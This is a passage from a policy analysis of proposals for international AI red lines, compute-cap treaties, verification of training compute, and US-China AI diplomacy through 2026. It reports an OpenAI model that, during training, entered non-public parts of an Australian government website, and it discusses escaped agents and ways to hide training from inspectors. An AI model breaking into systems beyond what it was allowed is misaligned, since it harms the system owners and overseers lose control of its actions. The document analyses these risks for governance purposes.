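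Ball also could not see how existing research would continue under a ban that lasts until someone proves superintelligence safe. He said he would have kept quiet about a statement that said "never". This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who had assumed the safety condition was there to win over people like Ball. At a UN side event in September 2025, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute responded more broadly to the fear that red lines would stop innovation, saying that "unbridled AI development" was not the same as progress, according to Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*. The institute wants companies to build controllable tools for specific problems, such as curing diseases. This would protect a lot of useful work, but it doesn't fully answer Ball's objection, because scientists may need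 to study systems close to the red line to learn whether anyone can cross it safely.

### What governments had done by December 2026

Governments had done much more to restrict how people use AI than how AI systems themselves behave. The EU's AI Act prohibits social scoring and some kinds of manipulation and biometric identification. In 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a non-binding recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons.

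Governments had mostly made promises about red lines for AI behaviours. Ministers who met in Seoul in 2024 promised to agree on common risk thresholds, which Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* called red lines, but they had still not done so. The nearest working equivalents were the thresholds in companies' own safety frameworks. A Chinese ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council in 2023 that people must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). This is close to the Global Call's example on shutdown, but China has not proposed an international rule requiring this ability.

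The Global Call's organisers hoped governments would endorse a first set of red lines at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, define them more precisely at the UN Dialogue in Geneva that July, and open treaty talks by December. Governments adopted only voluntary principles in New Delhi, and the Geneva meeting could produce only a co-chairs' summary.

The campaigners report contact with diplomats from more than 20 countries and six workshops in six months, where the same six subjects kept coming up: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This shows agreement on which subjects need red lines, which is easier to reach than agreement on how to word them. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), the report of a workshop with 76 experts from 16 countries, cautions that its proposed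 red lines do not represent a full consensus. The campaigners also count JD Vance among the leaders who support binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with his speech in Paris.

By early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement the Global Call asked for. The UN will hold its consultations on "common understandings" about AI in 2027, after the campaign's deadline.

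## What treaties were proposed, and how could compliance be checked?

The campaigners for red lines wanted an agreement that countries could enforce, but left its design to others. Four main designs were under discussion in 2025: an inspection agency like the one for nuclear material, a joint international laboratory, a treaty that caps the computing power used to train a model, and a standoff in which rival powers threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects. No government adopted any of them. Each depends on countries knowing what others do with their AI chips, which no country could reliably find out in 2025. The main technical studies that year concluded that countries could gain this ability within a few years if governments made a serious effort.

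### An inspectorate or a shared laboratory

The IAEA, founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Governments declare their nuclear sites and material, and inspectors visit to count what is there and install seals and cameras. The agency monitors more than 700 declared sites with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It cannot punish anyone itself, and its main recourse is to report apparent breaches to the UN Security Council.

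Guterres, Altman and Hassabis had all suggested something similar for AI. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) had already drafted a treaty that borrowed from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Members of an AI inspectorate would have to declare their large data centres and let inspectors in. They would also have to agree on what the inspectors should look for, which is harder. A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh, but AI inspectors would find the same chips whether a data centre was running a chatbot or training a model that could design viruses.

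The second design follows CERN, which European governments founded in 1954 to build physics machines that none of them could easily afford alone. In an AI version, countries would pool chips, money and staff to build the most advanced models together. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) consider such pooled projects easy to verify even today, because the partners can see what their shared institution does. They cite the European Coal and Steel Community, which put industries essential for war under a common authority in the 1950s.

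But the partners would see only what happens inside the laboratory. If a member also ran a secret national project, the laboratory would add a competitor to the race without ending it. Members would therefore have to stop frontier training everywhere else, and they would need inspectors to check that it had stopped. CERN publishes its results and does no military work, but a joint AI laboratory might produce a model that could help someone make a weapon, and it could hardly publish that.

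### MIRI's cap on training

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with current methods would lead to human extinction. Their draft agreement of November 2025 would start with the United States and China, each with a veto. It limits training by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a run:

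- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is prohibited.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the operator must submit its code and data beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Further training of models that already exist may use at most 10^23 FLOP.

These limits are low. DeepSeek used about 3×10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. MIRI's researchers chose a cautious figure because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins. They point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below existing levels, and that the United States and other powers scrapped dozens of large warships to comply.

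Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored site. Governments would have 120 days to find and register them all. With only 16 H100s, a developer would need about two years to reach the prohibited level.

The most controversial part is a ban on research into more capable general AI. Work on narrower systems, such as self-driving cars, could continue. Scher and colleagues call such a ban "normally a bad idea" but think the agreement would fail without it, because better methods would let developers do more with the same computing power. They also concede that their plan would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, that a government could abuse the monitoring powers it creates, and that the political will for it does not exist.

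According to the review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), most treaty proposals use training compute as their measure. Some researchers want to combine it with other measures because the link between compute and ability is an observed pattern, not a scientific law.

MIRI's draft may also have become outdated quickly. Its researchers thought the draft would be enough if governments adopted it soon, but warned that once a model could do much of AI research, governments would have to control how people ran that model as well as how they trained new ones. When Amodei sought a slowdown in September 2026, one of his reasons was AI's growing role in AI research.

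### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, expect rivals to restrain each other without a treaty. They think a voluntary halt would fail because armies want the abilities it would forbid.

Hendrycks and colleagues reason that if one country came close to superintelligence, its rivals would be in danger whether it lost control of the system or kept control and dominated everyone else. Rivals would therefore disable the project before it was finished. Large data centres are easy to attack, and burying one underground would take three to five times as long as building it normally. A government that understood this would not try for a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine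 of mutual assured destruction.

A government would begin by spying on the project, then secretly sabotage it, for instance by corrupting the training data to weaken the model. If that failed, it could openly hack the cooling or power supply and, in the extreme case, bomb the data centre or threaten a wider war. To keep the standoff stable, governments would tell each other in advance what they would attack and how. They would also build data centres far from cities, keep chips away from terrorists, and allow inspections to distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary online service.

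Under MAIM, a government threatens to attack a rival's AI project before it is finished, so it has to guess how far the rival has got. If it guesses too high, it may start a conflict over a harmless data centre, and if it guesses too low, it will act too late. Nuclear deterrence differs because governments threaten to retaliate only after an attack that everyone can recognise.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising strategy but warns that it could lead to military escalation. If developers learned to repel hackers, missiles would be the only threat left, which would be dangerously unstable. Deterrence would also probably slow AI development without stopping it.

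Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM already describes the relationship between the AI powers. Yet companies have kept building larger data centres that satellites can see. Either governments don't yet consider these projects dangerous enough to attack, or their threats to attack are not very convincing.

### How far does the nuclear comparison hold?

The nuclear analogy holds best for chips. Like uranium, they are physical objects, frontier training needs many of them, and few companies can make them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by independent scientists, notes that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines for the most advanced chipmaking. Governments that could monitor a handful of factories would know where most new chips came from.

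Anyone who obtains a finished AI model's weights can copy them at almost no cost, which is impossible with plutonium. The computing power needed for a given AI ability also keeps falling, while the amount of plutonium in a bomb stays roughly the same.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a poor political model too, because its inspections fall mainly on countries without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI inspectorate would have to start with the two most powerful countries. The treaties between Washington and Moscow are a better precedent. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, each side could post inspectors outside a former missile factory for 13 years. The inspectors could weigh the vehicles that left and sometimes x-ray them, but they could not enter the factory. Those checks were enough to find a missile, but they would reveal very little about what a data centre was computing.

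The world may also be able to tolerate fewer treaty failures with AI than with nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet most people still credit the treaty with limiting the spread of those weapons. If superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI believes, an AI treaty would have to prevent every such failure.

### Why a fixed limit gets weaker

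Suppose an agreement prohibits training runs above 10^26 FLOP. A chip that delivers 4×10^14 operations per second, about 40% of an H100's top speed, performs roughly 3.5×10^21 operations in 100 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore needs about 29,000 of these chips running for 100 days.

If better methods halve the compute needed for the same ability each year, a developer would need an eighth as much after three years, or about 3,600 chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the requirement has been falling to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, the developer would need only about 1,100 chips after three years.

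| Years after the agreement | Chips needed if compute halves each year | Chips needed if it falls threefold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 14,500 | 9,600 |
| 2 | 7,200 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 3,600 | 1,100 |
| 5 | 900 | 120 |

If the limit stayed at 10^26 FLOP while the compute needed to train a given model halved every year, then after three years a developer could legally use an eighth of the limit to build a model that originally required all of it. With the full 10^26 FLOP, the developer could build a model that would have taken 8×10^26 FLOP when the agreement began. To keep the permitted ability constant, governments would have to lower the limit to 1.25×10^25 FLOP.

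Cheating also becomes easier to hide when training needs fewer chips. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. A developer could also use fewer chips by training more slowly. A training run that needs 3,600 chips to finish in 100 days would need only about 1,000 if it took a year. Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute requirement about sevenfold, and another such discovery could make a limit ineffective before governments had time to react.

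Governments could respond by lowering the limit regularly. MIRI's draft lets the agreement's technical director change it immediately for 30 days, after which both the United States and China must agree. Governments could also restrict research on better methods, as MIRI proposes. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) doubt that any agreement can suppress a particular ability forever. They suggest using verification to learn about new abilities early, so that society can prepare defences before those abilities spread. That aim seems more realistic, but such a treaty would only delay the danger.

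### Finding the chips

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four checks. An inspector needs all four, because a country that wants to cheat will target the weakest one. The inspector must confirm that the country has no hidden groups of chips, that its known chips do no undeclared work, that it describes the declared work truthfully, and that this work complies with the rules.

A chip registry would help detect hidden sites. Each advanced chip would have an identity number, and its owner would report whenever it was sold, moved or destroyed. Inspectors would check a random sample of chips to see whether they were where their owners said. Under MIRI's draft, governments would update their registries at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before chips were moved.

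Smugglers could divert chips before anyone registered them, and a country with its own factories could secretly make more, which is a practical concern because China's chip industry is growing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that a company could also rent chips in a country outside the agreement. At first, the largest gap would be chips sold before the registry began. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship between 1.5 and 2 million H100s in 2024 alone. If 2% of the lower figure went unregistered, those 30,000 chips would be enough for the 10^26 FLOP run in the example. No international registry existed in 2025.

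Data-centre inspectors can compare the chips on site with the register, check that nobody has tampered with them, and look for hidden rooms. Satellite pictures and electricity records can help inspectors find undeclared sites, because a large data centre uses a lot of power and gives off heat. A government could evade detection by putting the chips underground, disguising the building, or spreading the training over many small sites.

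A government might even build a data center under water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated whether others could detect such a site, and that it was unclear whether anyone could build one large enough to train a frontier model. Baker and colleagues add that few companies have the experience to build one, so the government would have to involve outsiders who might reveal the project.

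The tools for inspection exist, and nuclear inspectors already use many of them, but in 2025 no international body had the right to use them in AI data centres.

### Checking what the chips did

During training, a developer saves the code, the data and copies of the unfinished model. An inspector can pick random parts of this record, rerun them on trusted chips and check whether the results match. Before handing over the record, the developer can give the inspector a "cryptographic commitment", a short string of characters calculated from the record. The string reveals nothing about the record's contents, but it will no longer match if anyone changes them later.

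Inspectors can use these records to catch a developer that describes a prohibited run as something harmless. But the developer might forge the record of a run that never took place, or leave a real one out. Inspectors could detect an omission with separate devices: power meters to estimate how much computing the chips had done, and taps on the network cables to sample the data sent between chips. If the declared runs accounted for only 70% of the computing, inspectors would ask about the rest. They could still miss a secret run small enough to fall within the meters' margin of error, and this becomes a bigger problem as dangerous models require less compute.

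In 2025 this method was still at the research stage. Harack and colleagues think specialists could design, build and install the external devices with perhaps only several months of concentrated work. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, because precise checks might require millions of devices, one for every chip, and the most thorough network taps would require manufacturers to redesign some equipment.

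The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a simpler system for rented chips. A developer would notify its government or an international body before a very large training run, and the cloud company would confirm the notification before providing the chips. The Board considers this technically feasible. The system would do little about a government or company that trains on its own chips.

### Chips that report on themselves

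Some AI chips already have security features that could help check compliance. "Secure boot" allows a chip to start only with approved basic software. "Confidential computing" lets two parties run an agreed program on data they keep hidden from each other. With these features, a chip could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. A stricter chip design would not run any work without a valid licence. On-chip mechanisms would give more detailed evidence than any other method, because every operation passes through the chip.

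Anyone cheating would have to break the chip's security, which past experience suggests is possible. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high official certification. A government with the chips in its own buildings could do far more. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after production, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

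Getting China and the United States to trust each other's chips is just as difficult. China would worry that an American chip contained a hidden means of spying or sabotage, and the United States would have the same worry about Huawei's chips. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

Britain's AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic to test AI safety without exposing either side's data. This is useful between partners, but confidential computing features are probably not secure against a hostile government. The UN Board reports that expert estimates of what it would take to build a system that rival states could rely on range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Because experts disagree so widely, it would be unwise to make a treaty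 depend on such a system.

### Spies and whistleblowers

Existing intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other country's consent, by recruiting insiders, intercepting messages or hacking. They would be most useful for finding hidden sites. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. But a government can protect a secret project by keeping the team small and watching it closely. Other countries also have trouble judging an accusation that rests on secret sources, as the mistaken American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 showed.

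Whistleblowers could reveal almost any violation, because frontier models have needed large teams. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. Inspectors could meet employees privately and regularly, protect their anonymity and offer rewards. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for contradictions. Baker and colleagues consider these methods relatively simple and ready to use, but say it is unclear how well they would work.

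A government might choose only loyal employees or threaten those who talk. It will also need fewer people as AI does more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could be required to train the AI systems doing this work to report violations, though somebody could remove that training.

The methods are stronger in combination. For example, a government that wanted to alter its chips would need engineers to do it, and any of them could become a witness. Harack and colleagues judge that compliance with rules on data-centre computing could not be verified in 2025 but could be after five years of serious work. They expect verification for AI in weapons to remain limited even then.

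### Secrets, open models and time

Governments may refuse to let a rival into data centres that hold military plans or a company's most valuable models. Proposals usually address this by limiting the information that leaves the building. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard together. An agreed program there would test a developer's records and release only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail". They also advise governments to keep AI chips away from other secret equipment. Rivals have accepted some exposure before, as when the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

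This answer works better for companies than for armies. A company mainly fears theft, and a one-word result gives a thief very little, but an army may not want to disclose even how many chips it has. MIRI's draft gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, but a government with a forbidden project would then have good reason to hide it at one of those sites.

Models with public weights are a harder problem. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with public weights. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using these models, and rely on the 10^23 FLOP limit to prevent major improvements to them. Their figures suggest that the limit would be hard to enforce. Sixteen H100s, which the draft leaves unmonitored, could reach 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days and five times that in a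 year.

Baker and colleagues reply that an agreement can still cover the next generation of models. That helps only if the open models already released are not too dangerous, and the strength of the open-weight model Kimi K3 weakened this argument in July 2026.

A verification system could also be out of date by the time it was built. If governments took five years to build it, a training run that needed 29,000 chips at the start might need only 900, or as few as 120, by the end. A system designed to find today's largest sites would miss it. Harack and colleagues try to allow for this by assuming rapid progress and training spread over many small data centres. In November 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues) was still exploring what the two countries could verify together.

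Governments could start checking compliance before the complete verification system is ready. The UN Board suggests starting with developers' reports and records that are hard to falsify. Staff interviews and whistleblower programmes could also begin early. MIRI's researchers suggest that governments could register sites with more than 100,000 chips within ten days, then those with more than 10,000 over the next 30 days, although the delay would give anyone cheating more time to hide smaller sites. Arms control has worked in stages before. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear explosions because they were hard to detect, and in 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap those at 150 kilotons.

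## Could the United States and China agree on limits?

By December 2026 the two countries had agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. According to the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, their presidents had also agreed that humans should take part in major military decisions. Neither government had accepted a limit on the models that it or its companies build. Whether they could ever agree on such limits depends partly on how well each can monitor the other and whether each believes that racing endangers its own country.

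### One meeting and one sentence in 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The White House and the State Department led the American side and the foreign ministry led the Chinese one, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says China saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing security risks. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the meeting stalled because political and technical officials did not face counterparts of the same kind.

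In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Before the talks resumed in 2026, Asia Society called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The commitment required little of either country, since neither had said it wanted a machine to make that decision. It also covers only the decision itself, so if a president ordered a strike because an AI system had misread radar data, that would still count as human control.

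The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without official talks on AI. Xiao is deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University.

### Chips and rare earths in 2025

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. By China's account, Xi named AI as one of several promising fields for cooperation, along with fighting telecom fraud and money laundering. Neither government announced talks on AI. The meeting produced a trade deal, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists Chinese promises on fentanyl, rare earth metals and the treatment of American chip companies.

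Chips were the part of AI that the two governments did bargain over. The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022, and it changed the rules repeatedly in 2025:

| Date | Change in American export controls |
|---|---|
| January and May 2025 | The Biden administration issues a rule limiting chip sales to most of the world; the Trump administration scraps it before it applies |
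| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell China the H20, a chip it had weakened to comply with earlier rules |
| July and August 2025 | The administration allows H20 sales again, in return for 15% of the revenue |
| September and November 2025 | A new rule extends the export blacklist to companies that blacklisted firms own; the administration suspends it for a year after Busan |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, in return for 25% |
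| November 2026 | The Commerce Department tightens the rules again, including for chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries |

The fees are hard to explain as a security measure, because paying them does not make a chip any less useful for training a dangerous model. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026), in a consensus paper from an unofficial dialogue on the digital economy, groups the H200 "chip tax" with the U.S. government's purchase of a stake in Intel as part of a more active state role in strategic industries. It is also not obvious that the sales have kept Chinese developers dependent on American technology, as they might have done. Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few H200s because it was building its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions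 should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The Busan deal shows that the two countries can restrain themselves when each has something the other needs. China paused new controls on rare earths, and the United States paused its rule on affiliates of blacklisted firms until 10 November 2026, as Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China* reported. Each could easily check the other's compliance, because importers know within weeks whether their shipments have arrived. In September 2026 the two leaders endorsed extending the results of the trade talks. Compliance with a limit on training AI models would be much harder to check, and cheating might bring a lasting advantage.

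Unofficial dialogues continued through 2025, including the scientists' meeting in Shanghai that called for verifiable red lines. Participants can test ideas that officials are not ready to discuss, but they can't commit a government to anything. For most of the year, there were also no official talks they could pass their ideas to.

### Why each side might race

A simple game shows why an agreement is difficult. Suppose each government can either hold back from building the most dangerous AI or race to build it. The numbers below are invented scores for each outcome, and higher is better. In each cell, the first is for the United States and the second for China.

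| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for the United States in both cases, and the same is true for China. Both therefore race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both held back.

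Now suppose they agree to hold back and each has some chance, *p*, of catching the other if it cheats. The only punishment is that the agreement collapses and both race. A cheat gets 4 if it escapes detection and 1 if it doesn't, so on average cheating pays

4(1 − *p*) + 1*p* = 4 − 3*p*.

Complying yields 3, so cheating is no better than complying once *p* is at least one third. This is fairly encouraging, because inspectors could miss most violations and still keep the agreement going.

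The required chance of detection depends heavily on the assumed payoffs, however. If detection comes late and the cheat keeps part of its lead, so that it gets 2 when caught, the required chance rises to 50%. If instead winning the race alone is worth 10 rather than 4, perhaps because the winner could dominate the loser permanently, the chance has to be at least about 78%. According to the technical studies of 2025, governments could not yet check compliance that reliably.

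Good inspection is also not enough to start an agreement, because a government that expects its rival to race openly still does better by racing, with a payoff of 1 rather than 0. Once *p* is above one third, the two countries could settle into either restraint or racing, depending on what each expects the other to do.

### When racing endangers the racer

The game so far assumes that the only danger in a race is losing it. If a developer might lose control of its own system, or criminals might steal it and start a pandemic, racing is also dangerous for the country that races. Suppose each country that races causes an expected loss of 2 points to both, because such a disaster would not stop at a border. The payoffs become:

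| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, −2 | −3, −3 |

Each country now does better by holding back, whatever the other does, so neither needs an inspector to make it comply. This becomes true once the expected loss from each country that races exceeds 1 point, the amount a country gains by racing in the original game.

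A smaller danger helps too. If each racer causes an expected loss of only half a point, both sides still have a reason to cheat, but the chance of detection needed to deter them falls from one third to one seventh. A government that takes the danger seriously can therefore accept much weaker verification.

This version is probably too hopeful, because being left behind is only mildly bad in it, whereas both governments may regard that as a disaster. If the country left behind gets −5 instead of 0 before any accident, then even with the larger danger, each side holds back only if it trusts the other to do the same. If it expects the other to race, it races too, knowing that this makes a catastrophe more likely. Persuading both governments of the danger would then not be enough, because each would also have to believe that the other had been persuaded.

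### Which version fits what the governments say?

Trump's public statements mostly fit the original game, with a large prize, and both he and Bessent treated the rival as the main danger. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in Ireland in September 2026, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). On the morning of his Washington summit with Xi that month, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department). Bessent argued in November that keeping the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

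But Bessent has also said the new dialogue should protect both countries from the risks of AI and prevent misunderstandings, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A government that feared only losing would have little reason to warn its rival that one of its own models had gone wrong. The administration seems to hold both views, and different officials stress different ones.

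Xi's words fit the dangerous race better. Standing beside Trump in September, he said both countries had the "capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control, Roytburg reported. China's conduct fits less well, because Xi came to Washington wanting looser chip controls, which would help Chinese developers go faster, and Beijing has not offered to slow them down in return. Beijing may fear the danger but fear falling behind even more, and trust matters most in that case.

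Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but that it is "very difficult to take aggressive action together" because both have declared how valuable AI is for global competition. Accusations of theft add to the distrust. Before the two leaders met in Beijing in May 2026, Kratsios alleged in a memo that Chinese organisations were stealing the most advanced American AI on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). If that is right, an American developer that pushes ahead also speeds up its Chinese rivals, so it gains less from racing alone than it appears to. American officials instead concluded that they should protect the lead more strictly.

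### What the two governments agreed in 2026

At their Beijing meeting, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments should talk about AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed this a few days later (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Their wider agreement on "strategic stability" was vague. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts and found that they meant different things by the same words, which she called "a mutually useful ambiguity".

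The talks began on 20 September in New York, where Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng. Xinhua's report on the trade consultations, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI, at the end. Including AI in the trade talks brings it to the attention of powerful officials, but they also have to spend time on tariffs, and trade negotiators may know little about how models fail. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted each delegation to include both senior officials and technical experts, to avoid repeating the mistake made in Geneva.

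Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days and produced a dialogue and an incident channel. A claimed understanding on military AI came in November.

| Subject | What they agreed | What is undefined | What anyone can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, September | To exchange views on AI's risks and benefits | The agenda, the members and any intended result | Whether meetings take place and who attends |
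| Incident channel, September | To set up a direct line for AI incidents | Which incidents count, who staffs the line and what follows a warning | Whether a test message gets an answer |
| November exchange | To hold a further round in or by November | The date and the subjects | Whether it took place |
| Military AI, November | By Bessent's account, to involve humans in major military decisions | "Major", "involved", and China's own wording | Almost nothing |

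The two governments use different names for the dialogue. According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the White House calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says both leaders agreed to use that term. The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and omits the new term. The difference is harmless in itself, but negotiators have not settled what to call the technology, and they might one day have to define a prohibited training run.

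A more important difference is over the purpose of the talks. Bessent expected them to cover pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over important decisions. China's public summary lists neither subject, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Kratsios warned that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". If American officials intend to discuss pre-release tests but refuse in advance to turn the results into rules, the most they can get is an exchange of methods. The two governments plan to share best practices for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026), although some of those methods would be risky to share.

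By 17 November the governments had not announced a date for that month's exchange, and neither seems to have reported a separate session since. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear whether they counted that as the promised exchange.

### Would anyone use the incident channel?

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. Both governments knew what the hotline was for because they already agreed on what a nuclear missile was.

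An AI incident is harder to recognise. In June 2026 an OpenAI model, during internal training and evaluation, got into non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. It is unclear whether the United States should have told China about such a case. No Chinese computer was involved and the harm was small, but the model had broken into a foreign government's system without anyone intending it to, and the next target could have been Chinese. A strict reading of "serious incident" would exclude the case, while a broad one would require so many warnings that officials might stop reading them.

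The channel would be most useful for an incident that looks like an attack. If an escaped American agent began disrupting a Chinese power company, Beijing might reasonably assume that the US government had sent it. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua warns that governments could easily misread such incidents as intentional escalation. A quick message saying "this is our model, we did not order this, and here is how to block it" could prevent retaliation. China might not believe it, since a government that had ordered the attack might send the same message, but technical details would help because China could test whether the suggested block worked.

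In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche says the two countries still lack shared criteria for when to warn each other and a common understanding of how to respond. There is also no obvious way to detect a failure to warn. Either government could hide an incident inside its own laboratories, and the other would learn of it only from a spy, a whistleblower or a journalist.

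Relations could break down just when the channel is needed. In August 2022, China suspended climate talks and several military contacts with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The dispute over Taiwan continues. The Heritage Foundation (2026) reported in September that a White House review was holding up an arms package for Taiwan worth more than $14 billion, and expected China to press for further delay. In Shenzhen, Xi warned that American conduct on Taiwan could cause serious upheaval in relations. A channel that technical staff test every week might survive a political crisis better than one that needs a minister's approval for each message. The two militaries also agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, which could provide a second channel.

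### The Shenzhen understanding on military AI

Bessent announced the understanding on military AI in a television interview on 20 November, the day after the leaders met. AsiaOne quotes him describing it in several ways that differ in scope. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would include a drone choosing whether to fire. He also said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should start without a human. Under these narrower versions, a general could order an offensive and leave every later choice of target to machines.

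Xi's published remarks on AI are more general and do not mention weapons or military decisions. According to Xinhua's Russian-language service, he said the two countries should prevent AI risks and always keep AI under human control. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the same meeting that regulation could hamper innovation. The leaders may have agreed on more in private. But until both governments publish the same sentence, the understanding is weaker than the Lima statement in that respect, even if it covers far more than nuclear weapons.

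Compliance would be difficult to check in any case. An officer who approves 100 targets in an hour is "involved", but has only 36 seconds for each. From outside, a missile strike chosen by a human looks the same as one chosen by software. The two armies could keep signed records of who approved each strike, but neither is likely to show them to the other. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

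### Do narrow agreements build trust or replace limits?

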